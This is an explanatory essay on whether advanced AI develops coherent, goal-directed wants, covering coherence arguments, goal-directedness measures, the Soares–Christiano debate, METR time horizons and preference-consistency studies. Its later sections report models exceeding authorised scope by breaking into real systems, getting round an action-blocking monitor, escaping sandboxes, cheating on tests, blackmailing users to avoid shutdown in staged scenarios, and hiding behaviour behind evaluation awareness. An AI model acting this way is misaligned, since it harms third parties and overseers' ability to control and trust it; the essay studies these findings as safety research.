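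The pressure does not apply everywhere. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is consistent, so it has no internal reason to change. Its owner might have a reason to change it, if the owner refuses to give thirteen blue balls for a red one and the agent then gives fifteen because it is Tuesday. Grace also does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. She notes that people still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

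Shah agreed with much of this. He thinks the coherence arguments work if an agent already cares about things and those things are fairly simple. He had been criticising the earlier step from being intelligent to caring about anything. He questioned, for example, whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything. Grace then distinguished having goals weakly from having them strongly, and the two largely agreed that coherence could push a system from weak goals to strong ones. Neither knew whether this begins as soon as a system has any goals or only when it is close to being a consistent maximiser.

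Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, had the more basic objection that he did not know what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser. Grace relies on internal preferences, but she explains them as a tendency to produce certain outcomes, which is again a fact about behaviour. Ngo compared utility to the health points of a character in a game. More health points are always better in the game, and real people also die if they take enough damage, but a doctor trying to design an artificial liver with the most health points would not learn much about livers. A commenter replied that a theory of health points would still be very useful for deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo accepted this, but thought that researchers use utility functions to reason about how to design AI, which is more like designing the liver.

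The gym example does not depend on a good account of internal preferences, which Ngo is right to say we lack. A developer can see that the assistant is wasting money without knowing how it represents its preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Grace wrote after the exchange, lists what an agent needs to correct itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, treat the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. A language model that people retrain every few months may meet few of these conditions, in which case most of the pressure towards coherence would come from its developers.

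### Is a goal or a fixed rule the better explanation?

Researchers have developed formal measures based on the idea that attributing goals to a system should help predict its behaviour. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A "device" follows a rule that maps its inputs to actions, while an "agent" chooses actions that serve a goal. They give each explanation a prior probability of one half and use Bayes' rule to update on what the system does.

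To test this, they moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation covered every rule that chose the triangle's next move from its last move and whatever was in front of it. The agent explanation covered four goals, one for each balloon. Both allowed for mistakes. For some of the paths, the table shows minus the natural logarithm of the probability each explanation gave the path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

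| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92% likely) |

The gap of 6.85 in the second row means odds of more than 900 to 1. The third row shows that a system can pursue a goal clumsily and still count as an agent. The fourth row's result depends on the extra assumption that agents sometimes change goals. Without it, the agent explanation scores 92.1 and the device explanation scores better. The classification therefore depends on which goals and rules the observer considers, and Orseau and colleagues accept that it is subjective.

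Whether a system counts as an agent doesn't depend on how it works inside, so it can be an agent without doing any explicit planning. For example, part of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go, is a network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Describing the network's mechanism would take an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well.

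### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

The grid test sorts systems into two groups. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. In simple cases, their formula is:

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [ln *p*β(action) − ln(1/*n*)]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, and the average is over what it actually does. Each decision has *n* possible actions, so 1/*n* is the probability of picking any one of them at random. The term *p*β(action) is the probability that a model agent pursuing the utility function with competence β would take the action. For a single decision, this probability is proportional to e raised to the power of β times the action's expected utility. The model agent is otherwise as random as possible, hence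 "maximum entropy". Because the best β is chosen, a system can count as goal-directed without being good at pursuing its goal.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is ln 2, because the model agent then goes towards the cheese with probability 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The score is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, about 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores ln 2, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

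This measure avoids Shah's problem only if the utility function can't depend on the system's own actions. Otherwise, every system that acts predictably gets the maximum score, as the twitching robot did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goal-directedness towards things outside the system, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little.

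The goal-directedness score also depends on which goal is tested. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid, an optimal agent's score fell, because more behaviours would have reached the target and success was therefore weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. A low score can also mean that the observer tested for the wrong goal. But long-term goals should be partly detectable in the short term. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's.

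### Tests on language models

These measures are hard to compute for large models in realistic settings. They also don't separate a system that isn't trying from one that isn't able. Everitt and colleagues, whose block-building tests showed that models often fail to use their abilities, addressed the second problem with a simpler formula:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

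Suppose random choices give a 15 cm tower on average, a model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and the model builds a 16.5 cm tower. It gains 1.5 cm over random choices out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. A weak model can score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

To estimate those abilities, they tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on each part of the task separately, then simulated how well each model would do on the full task if it performed every part as well as it had in the separate tests. The four full tasks used three to five blocks. In one, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it.

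Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap. Long conversations did not explain most of the shortfall, since Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

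Goal-directedness did not track capability closely. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the arrangement, so they got lower goal-directedness scores. This is evidence that a more capable model is not necessarily more goal-directed, but it comes from eight models and one kind of task. Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, because these kept inventing the results of their own actions. A low score does not show that a model lacks goals, because developers also train models to finish promptly, and a model may take too few measurements for that reason.

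In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour, which partly answers Ngo. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, move through grids towards a goal square. They used five grid sizes and six wall densities, with ten grids for each combination and ten runs on each grid. The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% with no added walls to 67% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

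When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this association interfered with the goal in the instructions, but it is much weaker than a standing goal to collect keys.

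The researchers then trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the larger model's internal activity. The reconstruction got around 70% of cells right and usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been optimal on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is suggestive, but a wrong move can match an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better (about 87% were optimal) than the reconstruction (82.5%). Simple changes to the model's internal activity also failed to change its moves reliably, so it isn't clear that the model uses this map to choose its moves. The study tested only one model, so it cannot show whether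 goal-directedness rises with capability.

### What systems do when nobody asks

All of these tests give the system a goal, so they reveal little about standing goals. Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, tries to measure what systems do without instructions. The scale rates seven aspects of agency from 0 to 5, once for when someone is using the system and once for when it is idle. To score 4 or more when idle, a system must still do something that arises from its own internal state after the evaluator removes every prompt, schedule and outside event.

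| System | Average in use | Average when idle |
|---|---|---|
| Airi (companion) | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent (task agent) | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus (task agent) | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code (coding agent) | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri (assistant) | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT (assistant) | 1.57 | 0.86 |

The scores for Airi deserve little weight, because Presgraves built it and was the only rater. The other five scores are provisional and come mainly from public documentation. Still, the low idle scores of Claude Code and ChatGPT fit how these products work. They run highly capable models, but almost everything they do between tasks follows a schedule.

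Activity when idle is an imperfect test for a standing goal. A companion program that produces remarks from its own memory could pass without pursuing any particular outcome. A system that pursues a standing goal during every task could still fail if its developers run it only when someone gives it a task.

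## Does doing long tasks require wanting things?

Coding agents and chatbots do very little between tasks, but that may only reflect how people use them today. In 2023, some observers were more hopeful because the first good language models could write code and pass exams without seeming to want anything. They asked when the people who had predicted goal-seeking AI would change their minds. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that the models' apparent lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks were really one fact. He argued that AI would come to want things as it learned to finish long and difficult work.

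The argument concerns only what a system must do to finish a hard job, so it would apply even to a system with many gaps in its preferences. It does not use money pumps or utility functions.

### From obstacles to wants

1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody can foresee.
2. To succeed anyway, a system has to return to the same target after each obstacle.
3. A system that keeps returning to a target wants it, in a behavioural sense.
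4. The target need not be the one that developers trained the system to pursue, or the one that users asked for.
5. If it is a different target, people who try to correct the system or switch it off are one more obstacle, and the system is good at getting round obstacles.

Soares uses "wanting" to mean goal-directedness, which comes in degrees, and makes no claim about feelings or inner mechanisms. In this sense, even a chess program wants checkmate. Standing goals enter the argument only when the system's target differs from the one it was assigned.

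Persistence matters more as tasks get longer. A system that recovers from 95% of obstacles would finish a task with 20 obstacles about 36% of the time, and a task with 100 obstacles less than 1% of the time. To finish the longer task 90% of the time, it would have to recover from about 99.9% of obstacles.

Soares uses an analogy with evolution for the claim about targets. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and it produced people who want good meals, warm nights and the admiration of their friends. Those wants used to lead to descendants, but the invention of contraception showed that people had not been aiming at descendants as such. Soares expects training to produce a similarly messy mix of targets, which went along with success in training but may lead to other outcomes later. He admits that he gives even less argument for this than for the rest.

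### Finding the way to a goal without having it

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, disputed the link between long tasks and wanting. One of Soares's examples of a long task was writing a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. Christiano pointed out that a writer can decide on the ending, note it down and then plant hints of it. The task is long but contains few surprises, so it depends more on good notes than on persistence.

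His main objection was that a system can be good at answering "Which action would lead to the most X?" without wanting X. If someone asks it about Y instead, it will answer equally well. A navigation app, for example, finds a new route after every wrong turn, so by Soares's definition it wants to reach the destination, but the driver can change what it wants by typing in another address.

A defender of Soares replied with an argument he had made elsewhere, that the world is too complicated for anyone to write out a full plan in advance. Suppose a biologist plans 30 experiments, each with two possible results that affect what to do next. A complete plan would need more than a billion branches. A question-answering system therefore cannot just output a complete plan and stop. It can output a plan that includes running another reasoner as events unfold, or it can take in the results of each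 step and return one action at a time. In the second case, the system and the person who carries out its answers together behave as an agent, and calling part of that agent a question-answerer does not make it safe.

This is correct about the behaviour of the whole system, and the harm from pursuing X is the same whichever component wanted it. But other commenters doubted that the component that answers the questions would have to care about the distant result. One of them imagined an AI working on a six-month project while a person rates each hour of its work by how promising it looks. Such training would more likely produce a system that aims at the reviewer's approval for the next hour than one that aims at the state of the world in six months. Many companies seem to work this way: they carry out plans lasting years with staff who mostly want to satisfy their managers. A defender of Soares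 answered that the staff do want something. That is true, but the danger depends a great deal on how far ahead their goals reach.

Hourly review has a drawback, because work that looks promising each hour may not succeed in the end. But training on final results is very slow. If a system works around the clock for six months, an hourly reviewer has nearly 4,400 chances to correct it, while someone who waits for the outcome has only one. So developers have both a practical reason and a safety reason to train on short stretches of work.

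Alex Turner, who proved the theorems about optimal agents keeping their options open, objected that an AI could do long tasks without having goals that hold across situations. It might stubbornly pursue working software in one session and balanced accounts in the next, with no further aim common to both. Christiano similarly objected that arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control what a system wants, whereas users can control wants that change with the prompt. In his view, Soares defines wanting so broadly that any useful agent has it, then draws conclusions that require a much stronger kind of wanting.

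One of Soares's defenders suggested that it would be clearer to accept that long tasks require wanting, and to ask separately whether people can see and change what a system wants. That is the best way to read the dispute. On this reading, the first three steps make a good case that long tasks require goal-directedness, at least when the tasks are full of surprises. They do not show that the goals outlast the task, and the danger comes mostly from goals that do.

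### Whether people become obstacles

Christiano thought lasting goals might come from reward. In his view, a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it. He expected this tendency to grow as models became more competent in general, and he gave long tasks no special role. On this account, how developers give rewards matters more than how long the tasks are.

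Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, later reviewed Soares's post and thought its central point was correct but obvious. Investors are disappointed that AI cannot found and run a company by itself, while people who worry about AI are relieved that it does not pursue long-term goals by itself. These are the same limitation, so developers who remove it to please investors also remove the reason for relief. Byrnes sees a similar connection between a model finding unexpected solutions and finding unexpected ways to cheat.

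However, he argued that none of this shows people will become obstacles, and gave three ways they might not. First, an AI could have another strong motive, such as acting with integrity, that overrides finishing the job when the two conflict. A salesperson can badly want a contract and still refuse to pay a bribe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also expects AI systems to have mixed motives. Second, an AI's goal might take a form that does not make betrayal attractive in new circumstances. Byrnes thinks this is possible in principle but is sceptical that it would work in practice. Third, people could decline to build AI that pursues long-term goals on its own, for example by keeping a person in the loop, although commercial pressure works against that.

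These possibilities make the disagreement easier to test. If Soares is right, models should become harder to stop as they get better at long tasks, almost regardless of what their developers do. If Christiano and Byrnes are right, models will still become more persistent, but their response to limits and interruptions will depend on how developers train them. By late 2026 there was evidence on both points.

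### How long the tasks have become

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sums up each model's results on long tasks as a 50% time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long a person would need, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The AI usually works for much less time than that. METR normally runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cyber-security.

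OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon has grown more than 17-fold since GPT-5, or just over four doublings.

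Growth has also sped up. METR found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew a little over threefold each year. Faisal puts the current doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth each year.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon, for example, could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

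An hour of human time also does not always mean the same difficulty for an AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The growth in time horizons since GPT-5 has been above 30 minutes, so the flat range does not account for it.

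Soares's argument depends more on a task's obstacles than on its length, and METR's tasks do contain obstacles. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could divide them up. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand. But the tasks are also tidy, with clear instructions and, in most cases, results that a computer can check. Earlier work by METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

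The gap remained in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Soares could fairly say that the work he had in mind, such as large and novel engineering projects, requires more of this kind of judgement than METR's older tasks do. Still, AI has moved a long way in the direction he described, from doing minutes of work to doing days of it.

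METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that losing track of the target was not the main reason it failed at long tasks. In six runs at each task lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had been drifting off course at random, with an even chance of success on each run, only about 3% of tasks would have given the same result all six times. Most of its failures must have come from something specific to the task, such as a missing skill, so longer time horizons don't reflect growing persistence alone.

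Cheating also complicates the measurements. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same standard software. The model exploited flaws in the tests or used methods that the instructions ruled out, in one case by extracting hidden code that gave away the answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts. The behaviour is also relevant to Soares's claim about targets, because the model was persistent and resourceful in pursuing a passing result, which is close to the assigned task but not the same.

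### When a task meets a boundary

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The models were running without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products. The tasks were long, with each run involving about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

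Anthropic faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and for being willing to risk harm to finish the exercise. It found no goals beyond the exercise, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. In some cases the models tried to stop. One, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon the task. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) similarly described these incidents, and a comparable one at OpenAI, as cases of models persisting with their assigned evaluations rather than pursuing independent goals.

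The incidents show strong goal-directedness within a task but provide little evidence of standing goals. Anthropic's search might not have found such goals, because it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet. A search for standing goals would check whether the same unrequested outcome turns up in unrelated tasks.

The models' behavior when they met resistance is more informative. Anthropic went back to particular moments in three of the incidents, changed what the model saw and ran it again.

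- **Claude Mythos 5** mostly carried on when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, even though it became more likely to mention possible harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
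- **An internal research model** stopped by itself during the original incident once it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran that moment, it stopped only about 5% of the time, so the original decision was probably lucky.

Anthropic also tested a tool that checks each action and blocks dangerous ones. This is close to Soares's final step, because a block is an attempt to interfere with the system. In a limited number of reruns, Mythos 5 often tried to get round the block with simple variations on the same action. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target and returned to gathering information. The internal model, which was about as capable as Mythos 5, rarely tried to continue after a block, although the tool would have blocked only 7% of its actions.

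Mythos 5 therefore behaved somewhat as Soares predicted, but a model of about the same capability did not. The difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that competence at long tasks is enough to make a system treat interference as an obstacle. The workarounds were unsophisticated, and Anthropic believes the tool would have stopped the model in most cases. But a few reruns of three incidents cannot show how any of these models would respond to a person who wanted to shut it down permanently.

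Staged experiments provide less comfortable evidence on that question. Anthropic reported in 2025 that, in scenarios researchers had written for the purpose, models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid shutdown. In later simulations, some agents secretly changed code and some mislabelled transcripts to affect what happened next. These results show that current models can treat a person as an obstacle in some circumstances. Because researchers designed those circumstances, the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

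Mythos 5 also crossed boundaries repeatedly in the UK AI Security Institute's test, the one in which it created fake identities. Internet access was deliberate in that case. The institute ran the exercise 43 times, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs in which the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations. That is too many to dismiss as a freak event, but the same model, given the same task, stayed within the intended scope about four times in five.

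### Did boundary-crossing fall as capability rose?

Anthropic simulated these situations to compare models. In one simulation, a model could complete a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted scope, and Anthropic counted how often it did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. In another, models did ordinary software work inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and could not finish without testing or breaking its limits. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest.

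| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The sandbox results mostly improve over time, except for Mythos 5, but the hacking exercise results do not. In that exercise, Mythos 5.1, the most capable of these models, did much better than Mythos 5 but worse than Opus 4.6, which is several models older. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order, because the results depend on an automated auditor that tries to provoke bad behaviour. The safer conclusion is that boundary-crossing did not rise steadily with capability.

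Later models did better again in a different test. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5 had used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for the new Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar contrast in a test of whether a model will exceed its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did.

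These rates fell by more than 90% within a few months, while time horizons kept growing. If competence at long tasks inevitably made models override limits, the rates should have gone up. The fall supports Byrnes's suggestion that a strong motive to finish can exist alongside a stronger motive to stay within bounds. It could also mean that developers trained their models on situations very similar to the tests, in which case the improvement might not extend to situations nobody has thought of.

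One reason for caution is that GPT-6 Astra's good result did not carry over to the next model in the series. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive than the company wanted and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

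The decision shows that a company can notice such a problem and act on it before release. It also means that comparisons of released models are too favourable, because companies hold back some of the models that do worst. Someone who saw only GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would not know that training had produced a less obedient model in between. Withheld models matter to people who hope to get useful work from AI, because developers often use models internally before releasing them.

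Training seems to explain much of the variation. Anthropic recreated part of the OpenAI incident in a simplified simulation, and none of its eight production models carried out the attack. Anthropic also tested a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in how developers score the work. That version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, compared with 0% for the ordinary Opus 4.8, so the difference came from the extra training.

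This is the best evidence for Christiano's account over Soares's. A model that has learned to seek reward by any means may carry the habit into situations where nobody asked for it. That habit is also the most plausible candidate for a standing goal in current models, because "get the highest score" applies to almost every task. But it is hard to tell from a model's behavior whether it has a general goal of scoring well or a collection of bad habits, and the two would need different remedies.

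Flawed training of this kind also happens outside experiments. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that an internal review in April flagged more than 10% of Anthropic's production training environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfigurations. Anthropic suspects that such environments contributed to the incidents, but it could not find a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Rates of biased reasoning did not rise during the reinforcement learning it examined, but they fell when it added more alignment training, so developers can evidently influence this behaviour without fully understanding it.

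### Models that suspect a test

Nearly all of these rates come from tests, and models increasingly notice when they are being tested. In every run with severe harm in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, the model had said that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of such runs by Mythos 5, the model correctly treated the whole environment as a simulation. In the other 24%, it took the computers to be real but thought the people it met were bots or actors.

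A model that suspects it is being tested may believe nothing is at stake and do things it would not do to real people, which makes the test overstate the danger. It may also behave better than usual because it believes its developers are watching, and the test would then understate the danger. The first effect may partly explain the high rates for Mythos 5, and the second may partly explain the low rates for later models.

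The second effect is a particular concern for Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security noted that it voices suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version had considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If the same share applied to the sandbox test, the model could cross the boundary in half of the cases where it had not considered this and in about 1% of the cases where it had, and its overall rate would still be 3.1%. There is no sign that it behaves this way, but the average alone cannot rule it out.

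Reading a model's written reasoning helps only up to a point. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 incident. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had misled it. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same results without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Analysis of the model's internal activity also gave weak evidence that the model was less sure than it claimed.

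Evidence from ordinary use avoids part of this difficulty, because the model has less reason to suspect a test. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* leaves out evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour. It includes 24 incidents from public sources, most of which METR believes happened during real use, and more than 100 solutions in which models cheated. But many of the public accounts contain very little detail, and the collection depends on which incidents companies choose to disclose, so it cannot give a rate to compare with the 3.1%.

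## Consistency of preferences in language models

We can't learn how consistent real AI systems are from arguments about money pumps. Language models are fairly easy to test, because a researcher can give a model thousands of choices and look for cycles in its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made the first large measurement of this kind in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair several times in both orders, so they could record how often a model preferred one outcome to the other.

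### Fitting a utility function

Mazeika and colleagues then looked for the utilities that best explained each model's choices. They allowed for some randomness by giving every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²)]

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average utility of 1.5, y has 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the expression in brackets is 1, and the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

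The fit was better for more capable models. Cycles were also rarer, making up less than 1% of randomly sampled triplets in the largest models. A model that chose between the options in each pair with equal probability would produce cycles in a quarter of triplets, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles.

Expected utility theory also requires consistency about risk. To test this, the researchers offered models lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100, and compared the utility a model gave to each lottery with the average utility of its prizes, weighted by probability. The difference shrank as capability rose, though no model matched expected utility exactly. The same was true when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the weighted average for the individual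 candidates.

Finally, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the utilities don't come only from the "A" or "B" answer format, but saying which painting one would save is very different from acting.

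Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, especially their strong preferences. This bears directly on loss of control because, if those utilities guided behaviour, capable models would have a reason to resist retraining. The researchers did not find current models actively resisting.

### Better versions of the same option

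Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubted that a good fit shows coherent values. They reasoned that a model that really prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. To test this, they took 146 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. Each outcome and its variants formed a seven-step ladder, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed a series of checks.

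The researchers compared every step of each ladder with the same 30 statements, using 20 trials for each pair. Each combination of a ladder and a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, so there are 3,000 curves for each model. A curve passes if the win rate never falls as the option improves. Ajayi and colleagues give this example of a curve that passes:

0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90

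If the fifth number is 0.48 instead of 0.65, the curve fails because the model chooses the fifth version slightly less often than the fourth, although the fifth is better.

On average, 59.5% of curves passed across 16 set-ups, which included some models both with and without written reasoning before the answer. The table shows results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The last two columns give the share of curves with a statistically significant trend.

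| Version | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Trend, reasoning off | Trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

Reasoning helped at every size, and Nano with reasoning did better than Standard without it. Size had a less predictable effect, since Mini beat Standard both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model's values more coherent. Three models from one company are too few to establish any trend with size. Still, Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model from 2024, passed 60.0% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a simple link between capability and coherence.

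Reasoning did not help every model either. With reasoning, Opus 4.6 improved from 76.0% to 80.1%, the highest score of any set-up, but the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Hybrid fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

### Why the two results can disagree

A utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes gives each outcome its own number. If the choices are consistent, suitable numbers always exist, but they give no information about an outcome that isn't on the list. For example, if a model prefers a good new hospital to a new park, utilities of 2 and 1 fit that choice. We can't work out from these numbers what utility the model would give an excellent hospital, and we could still fit its choices if it preferred the park to the excellent hospital.

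We would then doubt that the model had chosen the hospital for its quality. If the model also preferred the excellent hospital to the good one in a direct comparison, its preferences would form a cycle. That is roughly what happened with the ladders. When Ajayi and colleagues had models compare two steps of the same ladder, the models agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time. The inconsistencies appeared when the models compared those steps with something else.

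Mazeika and colleagues checked their utilities against choices left out of the fitting, but these were new pairs of the same 500 outcomes. The ladders test new outcomes, which matters more for predicting what an AI will do in situations its developers didn't anticipate.

The tests also differ in difficulty. Many pairs in a list that includes kayaks and asteroid impacts are easy to compare, whereas neighbouring steps on a ladder are deliberately similar. A curve also has six chances to fail. If each step independently had a 91% chance of not lowering the win rate, only about 57% of curves would pass (0.91⁶ ≈ 0.57). An average pass rate of 59.5% is therefore compatible with more than nine in ten steps not lowering the win rate. Some failures are also not cycles. For example, a curve fails if the win rate drops from 0.90 to 0.85, even though the model still usually chooses the ladder's option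 in both cases.

So the results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Capable models rank a fixed list of outcomes quite consistently, but their rankings extend only roughly to new outcomes.

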